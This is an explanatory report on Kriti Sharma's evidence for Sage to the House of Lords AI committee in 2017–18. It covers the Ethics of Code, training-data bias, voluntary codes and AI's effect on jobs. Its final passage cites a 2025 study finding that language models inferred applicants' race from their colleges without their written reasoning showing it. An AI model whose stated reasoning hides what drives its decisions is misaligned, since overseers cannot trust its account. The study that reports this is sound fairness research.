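# Kriti Sharma's evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017–18

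## The Lords inquiry and Sharma's part in it

On 7 November 2017 Kriti Sharma, then Vice President of Artificial Intelligence and Bots at the British software company Sage, answered questions from the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Lords is the unelected upper House of the UK Parliament, and its select committees are groups of members appointed to investigate a subject and report on it. Sage also sent the committee a written submission. The committee's report, *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018, quoted Sharma on biased data, research funding and small businesses. The call for evidence, the transcript and the report are all public, so readers can see what the committee asked Sharma and how she answered.

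### A temporary committee

The AI committee was one of four temporary ("ad hoc") committees that the Lords set up for its 2017–18 session. Lords of the Blog's *Examining polling, citizenship, artificial intelligence* (2017) describes how members of the House propose subjects, a Liaison Committee recommends some of them, and the House agrees the choice. That year 45 members sent in proposals. Lord McFall of Alcluith, who chaired the Liaison Committee, told the House in April 2017 that it had looked for subjects that suited members' knowledge, complemented the work of Commons committees, cut across government departments and could fit into a single session (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, *Monday 3rd April 2017*, 2017).

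On 29 June 2017 the House appointed the committee to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI and to make recommendations. It had thirteen members. The chairman was Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat and a partner in the law firm DLA Piper, who also co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI. The others included the journalist Baroness Bakewell and the Bishop of Oxford. Several had business interests in technology or defence. Lord Levene chaired General Dynamics UK, and Baroness Rock was a director of Imagination Technologies until November 2017. None declared an interest in Sage, or in IBM or SAP, the two firms whose executives appeared alongside Sharma.

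The motion of appointment, in Hansard's *Thursday 29th June 2017* (2017), allowed the committee to appoint specialist advisers, send for "persons, papers and records", travel within the United Kingdom and publish the evidence it took. The committee had to report by 31 March 2018. The motion did not give it the power to make law or to oblige ministers to follow its advice.

A committee of this kind can still have influence, but that influence can be hard to trace, and the influence of a single witness is even harder to establish. In the April debate Lord Higgins recalled serving on an earlier ad hoc committee, on personal service companies. The Treasury minister concerned had refused to let officials give evidence. The government then adopted many of the committee's ideas in a Budget and, Higgins complained, "gave us absolutely no acknowledgement".

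### From the call for evidence to the report

The House of Lords' *Call for evidence* (2017) opened the inquiry to the public on 19 July 2017. Anyone could reply by 6 September, in no more than six sides of A4. The committee's eleven questions ranged from the pace of technical change to the lessons of other countries' policies. Among other things, it asked how to deal with the "data-based monopolies" of some large corporations and when it is acceptable for an AI system to lack transparency. The question on ethics listed diversity as one of the issues that replies might cover.

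Submissions became the committee's property, and only those it accepted counted as evidence. It normally published these on its website, each under a number (Sage's is AIC0159). The committee then chose some individuals and organisations to question in person.

The hearings were public, and Parliament broadcast them live. Witnesses knew the likely topics beforehand, so they could prepare some of their answers. Afterwards, each witness received the transcript to check for accuracy and could send in further written evidence. James Luke of IBM, who sat on the same panel as Sharma, added a long note to the published transcript on how a driverless car might explain its decisions.

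The committee held 22 such sessions between October and December 2017. It also visited the AI company DeepMind, the BBC, and Microsoft's research laboratory and two start-ups in Cambridge, and went to the trade body techUK to meet companies working with AI. A data science firm taught members how to program a neural network, a type of learning software loosely modelled on the brain. The committee's main specialist adviser was Mateja Jamnik, Reader in Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge.

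The committee took its definition of AI from the government's Industrial Strategy White Paper of November 2017, which defined it as technologies that can perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating between languages. The committee added only that current systems usually have some capacity to learn or adapt. This definition is easily broad enough to include the sort of accounting software Sage was building.

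The report's printing date is 13 March 2018, within the deadline, and it was published on 16 April with 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations. The committee ceased to exist on publication, according to Parliament's page for it, the House of Lords' *Latest news*. After a committee reports, the government publishes a written response saying which recommendations it accepts, and the House holds a debate. The House debated this report on 19 November 2018, on Lord Clement-Jones's motion that the House "takes note" of it; the text is in Hansard's *Monday 19th November 2018* (2018). Such a motion lets members discuss a report without binding anyone to act on it.

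### One witness among many

The committee received 223 pieces of written evidence from the governments of Canada, China, Japan and South Korea; from Google, Microsoft and DeepMind; from charities, universities and law firms; and from private individuals. It also heard oral evidence from 57 witnesses, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Information Commissioner and two government ministers.

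Sharma's hearing, shared with two other witnesses, covers questions 76 to 84, which is nine of the 223, or about 4 per cent. This count is a rough guide, since one numbered question can include a long exchange. Question 80, on prejudice, contains answers from all three witnesses and two further questions from members. Still, the hearing was a small part of what the committee heard. A recommendation that agrees with something Sharma said may be due as much to other witnesses who said it too, or to views that members already held.

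Sharma spoke at the hearing as an executive of a firm with AI products to sell, and the committee heard a company's case along with an individual's opinions. The list of witnesses in the House of Lords report gives Sharma's name and post and records both oral and written evidence. The contents list of the oral evidence identifies the same hearing by the names of the three companies.

### Sage, Pegg and Sharma's job

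Sage sells software for accounting, payroll and payments. It was a FTSE 100 company, one of the hundred largest on the London Stock Exchange, with about 13,000 staff in 23 countries. Sharma told the committee that it served about 3 million small and medium-sized businesses. The press release *Sage shares core principles for designing AI for business* (Sage, 2017) gave a similar figure, but for a "community" that also included accountants, partners and developers.

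Sharma's standing as an AI developer rested chiefly on Pegg, a chatbot (a program that users operate by typing in ordinary language). Shortly before its public trial, Sharma, then Sage's head of mobile development, told IT Pro that work had begun about four months earlier (*Sage builds a "funny" accounting chatbot*). The aim was to make accounts, taxes and office paperwork easy for smaller firms. Sage launched Pegg in July 2016. Customers added it to the messaging services Slack or Facebook Messenger and could then record expenses or ask about their finances. The Mobile Ecosystem Forum's *Chat bots and accounting* (2017) gives the examples of asking who owed them money and how much they had spent on coffee in April.

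Sage reported that by June 2017 Pegg had tens of thousands of users in 135 countries, but did not say how often they used it. The company was then connecting Pegg to Sage One, its entry-level accounting service. Sharma announced this at a company event in Toronto, where Sage also published the Ethics of Code, its five principles for building AI for business.

Five months later, Sharma told the committee that she led AI work across Sage and, since the previous year, had been building a community of about 1,500 developers in London to share what they had learned. Sage had also announced "BotCamps", a programme to teach basic AI coding to school leavers aged 16 to 25. Sharma conceded that much of Sage's own AI was "not as sexy as robots and self-driving cars". It was meant to save small businesses time on routine administration.

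### The hearing of 7 November 2017

The session was about that unglamorous kind of AI. The House of Lords' *What do consumers need to know about AI?* (2017), a notice the committee published the week before, announced two panels for the afternoon. The first, at half past three, was for companies that make AI applications for other businesses. The second, an hour later, would cover the consumer's side, with Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice, and the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator.

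Sharma's two fellow witnesses came from much larger suppliers:

- James Luke was IBM's Chief Technology Officer for the public sector. An engineer, he had spent most of his career building AI systems for government agencies and companies, and had worked on Watson, the IBM system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.
- Andrew de Rozairo was Vice President for Customer Innovation and Enterprise Platform at SAP, Europe's largest software company. His team worked on data and machine learning with firms such as Vodafone, BP and AstraZeneca.

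The committee described each company in its notice but did not say why it had chosen them. The make-up of the panel suggests why it chose Sage. IBM and SAP could speak about governments and big corporations, which have specialists and large stores of data. Sage's customers were often firms with no finance department, and Sharma opened by telling members that Sage was "a little different to SAP" because it brought the perspective of such firms. All thirteen members attended.

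The notice listed the questions that members were likely to ask. These covered what AI could do for British businesses over the next ten years, what harm it might bring, what problems companies met in developing it, what part ethical principles played, and what training was available. Another question was how companies guarded against prejudice arising from training data or from a lack of diversity among engineers. Prejudice was therefore on the committee's agenda before Sharma spoke about it, so any influence she had on this subject must lie in the particular remedies and arguments she put forward.

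### How a system learns prejudice

Most current AI systems rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Bias here means a system's tendency to treat groups of people unfairly, whether because of the data, the algorithm (the procedure by which the system learns or decides) or the people who made the system. In their report, the members illustrated the danger with a system that screens job applications. Such a system typically learns from records of successful and unsuccessful candidates, and past interviewers may have rejected people, knowingly or not, for their age, sex, ethnicity or social background.

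Suppose a firm has records of 500 men and 500 women who applied for a job, and 200 people in each group had the skills for it. The interviewers hired 160 of the skilled men, 80 of the skilled women and nobody else. A system that learns from these records will estimate a skilled man's chance of being hired at 80 per cent and an equally skilled woman's at 40 per cent. If the firm tells it to shortlist everyone whose chance is above 50 per cent, it will shortlist every skilled man and no women, even though the interviewers hired one woman for every two men.

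Deleting the applicants' sex from the records may not cure this. Suppose 150 of the 200 skilled women had taken a career break, against 10 of the 200 skilled men, and that the interviewers paid no attention to breaks. They went on hiring 80 per cent of skilled men and 40 per cent of skilled women, with or without one. The system, which can no longer see who is a woman, now finds this pattern:

| Skilled past applicants (invented figures) | Men | Women | Hired | Share hired | Above the 50 per cent cut-off? |
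|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No career break | 190 | 50 | 172 | 72% | Yes |
| Career break | 10 | 150 | 68 | 43% | No |

If the next skilled applicants resemble the last, the system will shortlist 190 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women. Its data has never included anyone's sex, but the career break serves as a proxy for it.

A common proposal for reducing bias is to use a representative training dataset, in which the groups a system will affect appear in fair proportion. This addresses a shortage of records about a group, rather than unfair judgments in those records. If the firm's records had included only eight skilled women, the system's estimate for women would have been based on eight decisions, and changing one of them would have moved it by more than 12 percentage points. More records of women would make the estimate steadier. But in the example above, half the applicants are already women,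 and adding thousands more whom the same interviewers had judged in the same way would only confirm the pattern. The committee recognised in its report that bias can arise both when data give an inaccurate picture of society and when they accurately reflect something unfair in it.

At the hearing, "bias" did not always have both meanings. Luke told members that when engineers talk about bias in machine learning, they mean training data that do not represent the real world, or the part of it where the system will be used. The invented hiring records could be unbiased in this sense, because they report the firm's decisions exactly as the interviewers made them.

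## What Sharma and Sage put in writing

Sage released the Ethics of Code, which included the company's approach to bias, on 27 June 2017, two days before the House appointed the committee. Over the next fourteen months, Sage submitted written evidence, Sharma wrote a newspaper article about the inquiry, and Sage published a longer policy paper.

It is hard to say how far the code expresses Sharma's own views. Stephen Kelly, then Sage's chief executive, credited it to her in *AI*, a 2018 article for the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, but in its press release Sage described it as a set of values the company had developed while building Pegg. Sharma certainly endorsed the code. She launched it herself and, four weeks after the hearing, presented it again under her own name in *Five core principles for developing AI for business* (Sharma, 2017).

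### The Ethics of Code

The code has five principles, and Sage explained each in a few sentences in *Sage shares core principles for designing AI for business*. Sage left open much of what a developer would have to do, so the second column below describes what each principle would mean in practice.

| Sage's principle | What a developer would have to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
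| AI should reflect the diversity of the users it serves | Find and filter out bias and "negative sentiment" in the training data | How the product treats different groups of users, but not the data behind it |
| AI must be held to account – and so must users | Record what the system did and name someone who answers for it | Whether the firm names anyone and handles complaints, but not its records |
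| Reward AI for "showing its workings" | Reward the system in training for how it reaches a result, as well as for the result | Very little without access to the training |
| AI should level the playing field | Build products that disabled people can use, for example by voice | Most of it, since disabled users can try the product |
| AI will replace, but it must also create | Train people for the work that automation opens up | How many people the firm trains and who they are, but hardly ever whether its product created jobs |

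Sage's text under the heading about "workings" was about reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Sage wanted the reward to depend partly on whether the program had respected human values in getting those results. The text was not about making AI systems explain their decisions, though the heading sounds like a demand for that.

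Suppose a program learns to chase unpaid invoices and earns one point for each pound it collects. If a polite reminder brings in £60 on average and a threatening one £80, the program will learn to threaten. If the developer deducts 30 points for each threat, a threatening reminder scores only 50 and the program will learn to be polite. If the deduction is only 10 points, a threatening reminder scores 70 and the program will still learn to threaten. The developer makes the ethical decision by choosing the size of the deduction, which customers don't see. They may get a politer program, but still no explanation of what it does.

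Sage argued that people start to trust an AI system after only a few useful exchanges, and that technology should not become "too clever to be accountable". It compared AI with the expert professions, whose members have to answer for their mistakes. But a client can sue a careless accountant, and a professional body can expel one, while neither can do much to a chatbot. If Pegg had entered a £400 purchase twice and the customer had then filed a wrong tax return, the blame might have fallen on the programmer, on Sage, or on the customer for not checking. Sage's principle that AI should answer for its decisions "just like humans" does not help decide who is to blame. The principle's heading also makes users accountable, but Sage did not explain for what. The House of Lords committee found no consensus on whether existing legislation could deal with harm from faulty AI systems, and asked the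 Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to clarify the matter.

The principle on the "playing field" was about access to work. Sage argued that voice technology and social robots could help people with sight problems, dyslexia or limited mobility, and give employers a wider choice of recruits. A blind bookkeeper can find out in an afternoon whether an accounting program works by voice, but only employment figures could show whether such programs lead employers to hire more blind bookkeepers. In the ITU article, Kelly extended the idea to the people who build AI. He urged firms to recruit writers, linguists and sociologists, and to support training for people who had not been to a leading university.

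Under the last heading Sage accepted that AI would take over some tasks. It predicted that the "robotification" of work would create new opportunities and free people to concentrate on what they do well, such as building relationships and caring for customers. It also accepted a duty to train them. Its own contribution was small for a company of its size. Sage promised in *We have more to gain than fear from AI* (2017) to put over a hundred young people through its BotCamps in six months. By 2018 it was also piloting a FutureMakers Lab, which taught AI skills to young people up to the age of 18. Both schemes were for people at the start of their working lives, so they excluded mid-career bookkeepers, whose routine tasks Sage's software was designed to take over.

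Sage claimed that Pegg, its chatbot for recording expenses, showed "100% compliance" with the code, but it did not describe a test. A test is hard to imagine for some of the principles, such as the one about creating jobs, which a chatbot cannot comply with by itself.

### The written evidence and the City A.M. article

Sage's submission to the committee, AIC0159, should be the fullest statement of its position, but Parliament's entry for the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Written evidence volume* (2018) contains no text, so this report cannot give the submission's date, signatory or arguments. The submission seems to have influenced the committee less than the hearing did. In the passages of the committee's report on biased data and on small firms' records, every footnote to Sharma's or Sage's views cites the hearing.

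Sharma made her own case in *We must lay the ethical groundwork for artificial intelligence now*, an article in the London business newspaper City AM, where she said she was giving evidence that day. She complained that people wrongly portray AI as a being, when it is already used in film recommendations and personal finance. She was pleased that most people in a recent Sage survey were optimistic about AI, but worried that nearly half of the consumers had "no idea what AI is all about". Her first remedy was education, which she thought had to cover accountability and diversity in AI development as well as the technology.

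Sharma warned that businesses that did not adopt AI would "get left behind", but also that if society waited until AI was widespread, it would have missed the chance to lay the ethical groundwork. A firm that took both warnings seriously would have to adopt AI quickly, yet settle the ethics first. Sharma probably thought the Ethics of Code resolved this tension, since a company can adopt a code in weeks. She did not ask for a law or a regulator, or say who should lay the groundwork if companies failed to. She wrote that AI would drive "the next evolution of work" by raising productivity, but did not mention the work it would replace, the half of Sage's jobs principle that employees might find alarming.

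### The 2018 policy paper

Sage published "Building a Competitive, Ethical AI Economy" on 7 August 2018, nearly four months after the committee's report, so the paper cannot have influenced that report. It grew out of a discussion Sage hosted under the Chatham House Rule for government officials, business leaders and non-profit organisations. The rule lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so readers cannot separate Sharma's ideas from those of the other guests. Her statement in the press release, *Sage calls for businesses to define the ethical principles that guide AI* (2018), however, repeats a phrase about the danger of "overhyping and objectifying AI" from the City A.M. article. In the same release, Sage cited her appearance before the committee as a sign of the code's standing.

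The main change was that Sage now wanted managers to answer for AI, whereas in 2017 it had written of holding the technology to account. Wired-Gov's *Sage report on Building a Competitive, Ethical AI Economy* (2018), a summary by the trade body techUK, which had taken part, lists the tasks for business. Companies should write ethical rules for technology into their corporate governance, discuss them at every board meeting and include them in staff performance reviews. They should also test AI systems before release and monitor them afterwards. An outsider could check whether several of these tasks had been done from board papers or test reports, if a company agreed to publish them.

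Sage also suggested that bodies such as the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors and sets the UK's corporate governance code, could guide firms on good practice. It wanted industry experts to familiarise regulators with the technology before any formal investigations began, which would have given companies an early chance to influence regulators' views of it. It said the government should review the need to enforce national or international standards "to ensure a level playing field", a suggestion it left out of its press release.

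The paper's proposals on jobs went beyond the BotCamps. Sage called on businesses to invest in retraining and to use staff data to forecast which skills they would need. It asked government to redirect existing skills funding to people whose jobs would involve close contact with AI. Bias had become less of a priority, however. Diversity came first in the Ethics of Code, but neither Sage's release nor techUK's summary includes it among the tasks for business or government.

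### Can a company's own principles do the job?

The best argument for voluntary principles is that companies can adopt them faster than Parliament can legislate. Sage had a code before the Lords committee existed, and nine years later Parliament still had not passed a general AI law. In June 2026 Lord Holmes of Richmond, who had sat on the committee, was still asking the House for a cross-sector AI bill "now" (Hansard, 2026). Developers also know things that legislators do not, such as where their training data came from and which errors customers report. The committee accepted part of this case in 2018. It thought AI-specific regulation inappropriate at that stage, and named adherence to ethical codes of conduct among the main ways to counter developers' prejudices.

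Self-interest can also push suppliers to make AI explainable. In *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2026), Sage reported research with the market analysts IDC in which seven in ten finance leaders said they would reject AI outputs they could not explain. Finance staff were spending an average of 12.9 hours a week reconstructing, checking and defending such outputs. Sage has a product to sell with these figures, but if they are even roughly right, accounting software suppliers that ignore explainability will lose customers.

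That pressure protects only the people who choose the product, such as a finance director who can refuse software that gives no reasons. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software, or a clerk whose job it has replaced, has no contract with the supplier to cancel. The principles on diversity and jobs were meant to help these people.

Sage gave its code no other means of enforcement. It set no threshold for bias, no deadline and no penalty for a breach, and it judged its own compliance. Kelly's assurance in 2018 that Sage made sure its developers "strictly adhered to" the code had no published evidence behind it, and neither did the "100% compliance" claim. Sage now describes a more definite procedure in *Building AI responsibly*. It says it assesses every new AI product against its ethics principles before anyone writes code, and that it has adopted the risk management framework of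 NIST, the US standards institute. This improves on the code's five headings, but the public still has only Sage's word that it follows the procedure.

A firm that pays for careful testing also has higher costs than a rival that skips it, and a voluntary code cannot make the rival test. Sage conceded this in its paper when it raised the possibility of enforced standards for the sake of a level playing field. A code like Sage's can quickly change how a willing company builds its products, but it cannot bind an unwilling one or give outsiders good grounds for telling the two apart.

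### Does AI create work as it replaces it?

Sage's prediction about jobs can now be compared with some British evidence. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records what four witnesses said on the subject on 8 July 2026. Carl-Benedikt Frey, a professor who studies automation and employment, said that AI was not yet having much effect on labour markets, apart from pockets such as translation and coding. Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, agreed that total job numbers had changed little. Neither mass replacement nor mass creation of jobs is visible in the totals so far, although Frey warned that the data are too poor to track changes as they happen.

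Frey argued that AI's effect on jobs depends on how firms use it. Firms that use AI to do their existing tasks more efficiently will replace some workers, while firms that use it to develop new products and industries will create jobs. By this test, Sage's accounting tools would mainly replace workers, since they are meant to save small businesses time. They create work only if the owners put the time saved into something new. Frey thought smaller and younger firms were the most likely to do that, which favours Sage's case because its customers are small businesses. But he also used accounting as his example of work that might move abroad. If AI makes the work easier, firms may hire accountants in Manila instead of the City of London.

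Sage's hope that people would be left with the more human part of the job found less support at the same hearing. Adam Cantwell-Corn, who spoke from the trade union side, described call centres at British Gas, where 500 workers were about to lose their jobs, partly because customers were using AI chatbots. The remaining staff were taking the hardest calls, from angry customers or about problems with no easy solution. They had asked for their pay and conditions to reflect this, but according to Cantwell-Corn the company refused to discuss it. This is one side's account of one employer, but the workers it describes are doing what Sage said people were good at, caring for customers, and they find it more demanding.

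Frey pointed out that even where new work appears, firms may hire people who already have the right skills instead of retraining their existing staff. Thomas was a little more hopeful about office workers in finance, the group closest to Sage's business. She thought they were among the workers most exposed to AI but had clearer routes into other jobs than taxi drivers. Those routes require training, and Cantwell-Corn told the committee that British private employers invest less in the skills of their existing workers than private employers in any other OECD country.

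## What Sharma told the committee in person

Sharma spoke in response to all nine numbered questions at the hearing on 7 November 2017. She gave her fullest answers to question 80, on prejudice, where a member asked for something firmer than guidelines. She said little or nothing on some other subjects, including data monopolies and retraining adults.

### Small firms and the 55 per cent

Lord Clement-Jones asked what advantages and disadvantages AI could bring to British businesses over the next ten years. According to the House of Lords transcript, Andrew de Rozairo of SAP replied that many firms lacked usable data, either because they had not collected enough or because they kept it in separate, unconnected systems. Sharma said that among Sage's small customers, young companies that already ran on cloud software were taking up AI readily. But some 55 per cent of small businesses, she said,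 were still using "pen and paper, Excel spreadsheets, fragmented datasets", and wanted to get their records online before they thought about AI.

Lord Clement-Jones concluded that these firms had "not even gone digital yet", and Sharma answered "Exactly". Her figure doesn't fully support that, because it combines firms that kept their accounts in Excel with firms still on paper, and doesn't show how many were on paper. Firms using Excel had already gone digital, and software can read their spreadsheets far more easily than a box of receipts.

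Sharma gave no source for the 55 per cent figure. In the same answer she cited Sage's own research for the finding that businesses spent 120 days a year on administration, which she valued at £34 billion in lost output. The 55 per cent may have come from the same research. The committee repeated the figure in its report, citing only her answer.

The Office for National Statistics now measures small firms' use of AI directly. Its *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses*, published in July 2026, reports that 28 per cent of firms with up to nine employees were using at least one AI technology in the second half of June, compared with 49 per cent of firms with 250 or more.

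Other surveys give very different answers. Paul Wilson of the Federation of Small Businesses, a lobby group, said in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that up to 55 per cent of small firms were knowingly using AI, which matches Sharma's number only by coincidence. Image Reports' *AI fears despite growth in use* put the federation's figure for 2023 at 20 per cent. Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* drew on a representative survey of 1,320 firms with fewer than 250 employees in May 2026. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reported that only 21 per cent of them used AI regularly and 6 per cent had built it into daily work across the business. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference, since an owner who once asked a chatbot to draft an email counts as using AI, but not regularly. The official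 figure is the safest guide to how many very small firms use AI at all.

Sharma told members that firms still using paper records had "an opportunity to leapfrog". General-purpose chatbots have made this more plausible than it was in 2017. Wilson described plumbers who use AI between jobs to turn their notes into quotes, which they can do without a digital ledger. The kind of AI that Sage was selling needs one, because a program cannot chase an unpaid invoice without a record of who owes what. Dave Sellick, an accountant with about 50 smaller businesses as clients, told the same Business and Trade Committee hearing that generative AI should not run a firm's finances from end to end, because its answers are plausible but not necessarily correct.

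### Jobs, skills and expectations

Lord Giddens pointed out that automation had already removed most manufacturing jobs and was now reaching office work. De Rozairo said AI was helping people do their jobs, not replacing them, and gave the example of matching customers' payments to invoices. James Luke of IBM said that technology had changed work throughout history but "we have never seen a reduction in jobs". Sharma was a little more guarded, saying there might be "a significant shift" in certain existing jobs but new ones would appear. She said her own team already employed a linguist to design a chatbot's conversations, and accountants had told Sage that they expected to do more advising, but these two examples are weak evidence about employment as a whole.

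Baroness Bakewell asked whether universities were doing enough. Sharma, who had graduated in computer science seven years earlier, said students were learning material that would be out of date by the time they left. She wanted courses to attract people who could apply ready-made AI tools to practical problems, as well as people who could build them. When Lord Levene asked how smaller companies could judge the cost of AI before committing to it, she did not explain how, but said suppliers such as Sage, SAP and IBM should build platforms that gave them the most value for the least investment.

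Lord Holmes then asked what problems the companies had met in developing AI. De Rozairo complained of customers who treated AI as a matter for the IT department, and Luke said it was hard to define the problem to be solved. Sharma complained mainly of inflated expectations, which she blamed on Hollywood. She added, unprompted, that Sage gave its chatbots neither a male nor a female personality, and that it believed users should know whether they were talking to a person or a bot.

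### Ethics as a matter for boards

When the Bishop of Oxford asked what part ethical principles played, Sharma presented Sage's Ethics of Code. She included a rule that AI should not pretend to be human, which is not among the written version's five headings. She also connected the "level playing field" principle with start-ups and shared resources, whereas Sage had published it as a principle about disabled people's access to work. The bishop said he liked that there were only five principles.

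Sharma took no part in the panel's main exchange on transparency. Lord Hollick asked Luke whether AI systems could explain themselves, as other witnesses had said they could not. Luke replied that a single component, such as an image classifier, might be unable to give reasons, but that engineers should build the whole system so that it could. This was more lenient than the view of Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, who had told the committee three weeks earlier that it should "always" be possible to find out why an AI had made a decision (Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2017).

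Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the companies expected their customers to follow these principles. De Rozairo said SAP could encourage this but did not require it by contract. Sharma said developers who built on Sage's platform should meet its standards, much as Apple screens every app in its store. She worried that ethical work depended on volunteers who happened to care about it, and said of such work that "this should be the norm". She also doubted whether the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology firms, was much use to an individual developer in one company.

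The bishop asked which body should regulate. Sharma replied, "I would not even call it regulation", and compared what she wanted to a company's social media policy. She said senior executives should take responsibility, and agreed when Lord Clement-Jones suggested the "comply or explain" model, under which companies follow a code or say publicly why they have not. When Baroness Grender pressed her on how to make this happen, she proposed that government help companies merge their codes into an "ultimate checklist" for boards. A listed company's shareholders may read its explanation and object, but the lone developer she had just mentioned may have no board or shareholders. Her remedy would therefore work least well where she thought help was hardest to get.

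### Four proposals on prejudice

In question 80, Baroness Grender said that guidelines felt "a little passive" and asked for "some very specific proposals". Sharma replied that she was probably just as bothered by the problem, because algorithms were already helping to decide who got hired, fired and promoted.

She began with diverse datasets. "It is not that hard", she said. "We now have the ability to create these." Where data did not exist, companies needed to work together and "focus on open datasets", meaning data that anyone may use. The committee had other evidence that creating datasets could be very hard. Mercedes Bunz, a media scholar, told it in writing that sorting the roughly 14 million images in the ImageNet database had, at its peak, employed 48,940 people in 167 countries, according to the House of Lords report. Sorting cannot fill the gap in recruitment data, because a firm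 knows how the people it hired have performed but not how those it rejected would have done. Two questions later, Sharma herself gave a reason why open data would be scarce, when she said that companies could not simply open everything because of commercial sensitivity, security and compliance rules.

Her second proposal was to search actively for bias, because no message would appear on a screen to warn of it. She said researchers had done interesting work on detection, but "it has not been commercialised at the same level" and it needed "more funding from government". She suggested Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, or the government's Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which paid for research and development on set problems. She said such bodies already supported robotics and AI, but not enough work on bias and ethics. De Rozairo also wanted better detection tools, but Sharma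 was the only one of the three to ask for public money for them.

She did not explain why the market would fail to pay. The problem that weakens voluntary codes probably applies here too, because testing costs a firm money and much of the benefit goes to job applicants, who are not its customers. That is a fair argument for funding shared tools, but a weaker one for paying a company of Sage's size to check its own products.

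The third proposal concerned personality and tone of voice. Sharma objected to "servile female assistants" that switch on lights and book cabs while AI bankers and lawyers have male characters, and asked why AI needed a gender at all. She named no products at the hearing, but two years later, in *How AI risks replicating the prejudices of the past*, Sharma (2019) gave Alexa and Siri as examples of the female assistants and IBM's Watson as an example of the male characters.

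Sharma's final point, which she called a "wild card", was that AI had "an elitism problem". A recent government-commissioned review, led by Dame Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, had dealt with master's and doctoral places, but Sharma wanted more for young people who might never go to university. Luke agreed about diversity and said his daughter had been the only girl in her school computer science class. He argued for diversity on commercial as well as moral grounds, because he thought diverse teams made better products.

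Baroness Grender later asked who should detect bias. Sharma said, "In the systems we build we should do it". She added that researchers should publish the datasets behind their papers so that others could check the results. She did not propose an outside inspector.

### A tool that flags unequal reviews

Before that last exchange, Sharma had asked to make one more point: AI could also help to correct human bias. Her example was staff performance reviews. If managers treated different categories of people differently, the machine would respond, "That looks weird. Would you like to reconsider that?" She did not describe how it would work, but a tool of this kind would have to go through roughly these steps:

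1. The firm gathers past reviews, together with each employee's job, rating and sex or ethnicity.
2. Someone decides what unequal treatment looks like in writing. It might be criticism of a person's tone instead of their work.
3. A program reads all the reviews and marks those that contain it.
4. The program compares groups of employees who have the same job and rating, and calculates whether chance could explain the difference.
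5. When a manager drafts a new review with a remark of that kind, a prompt appears and the manager decides whether to change it.

Suppose a firm has 200 women and 200 men in the same grade, all rated "good", and the program finds criticism of tone in 60 of the women's reviews and 20 of the men's. A gap of 30 per cent against 10 would almost never arise by chance in groups of this size. Suppose also that one manager reviewed ten of the women and ten of the men, and criticised the tone of three women and one man, which gives the same percentages. If four of those 20 people were picked at random, three or more would be women 29 per cent of the time. The firm therefore has good evidence of a problem overall, but Sharma's prompt goes to the individual manager, against whom there is hardly any evidence.

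The tool also needs a measure of performance that does not come from the same managers. If they mark women down, the women rated "good" will be better at their jobs than the men rated "good", and comparing the two groups will hide part of the unfairness. The tool cannot learn what is normal just from the firm's old reviews, because if managers have always criticised women's tone, another review that does so will not look unusual.

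Sharma's other example was a meeting in which a woman makes a point, a man repeats it and people remember only the man. Software would have to record and transcribe what everyone said to detect this, and many employees might dislike that more than being overlooked.

### Are machines unbiased until people train them?

Sharma introduced the idea by saying, "Humans are biased; machines are not, unless we train them to be." De Rozairo had just made a similar claim. He said that once a company recognised bias in its training data, it could choose a different set, and the machine would then behave consistently, which one could not expect of a person.

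Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the standards arm of the engineers' body IEEE, had told the committee almost the opposite on 17 October. "You can never be neutral; it is us", he said (question 24 of the House of Lords transcript). He argued that people's preferences get into algorithms and engineering systems as well as data, and that the most engineers can do is make those preferences explicit, so that somebody can be held to account. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, made the more technical objection that the way an algorithm processes data may worsen a bias, hide it or even create one. The committee quoted this written evidence in its report.

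A developer's choices can do this even when the records are accurate. In the invented hiring example earlier, the developer's choice of a 50 per cent cut-off left no women on the shortlist. The developer also chooses what to predict. If a good employee is defined as one who stays for ten years, the system will give lower scores to people likely to leave to look after children, however well they work.

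Repair is also not always as easy as de Rozairo suggested. The committee noted that Google's image software had failed to distinguish between gorillas and black people, and that Google had still not fixed the problem nearly three years after it came to light. Instead, Google had stopped users of products such as Google Photos from searching for gorillas.

Sharma's claim is easier to defend if "train" covers everything people do when they build a system. She had told Lord Holmes that bias could be in algorithms and "even design principles", and she wrote in her 2019 article that it also emerges during design when teams are not diverse. On this reading, a machine has no prejudice of its own and any bias it shows comes from people, which is close to what Karachalios said. But the exception then covers nearly every machine that judges people, because people choose its data and goals.

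Researchers can test a language model for bias by giving it the same CV under different names. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and Mingzhu Tai had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, randomly assigning the applicants' apparent sex and race. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, and gave Black men lower ones. If employers hired everyone above a fixed score, these differences could change an applicant's chances of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

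Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks made the task more like real recruitment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also from 2025. Earlier work had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove the bias. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Models could also infer an applicant's likely race from the college on the CV, and their written reasoning did not reveal this.

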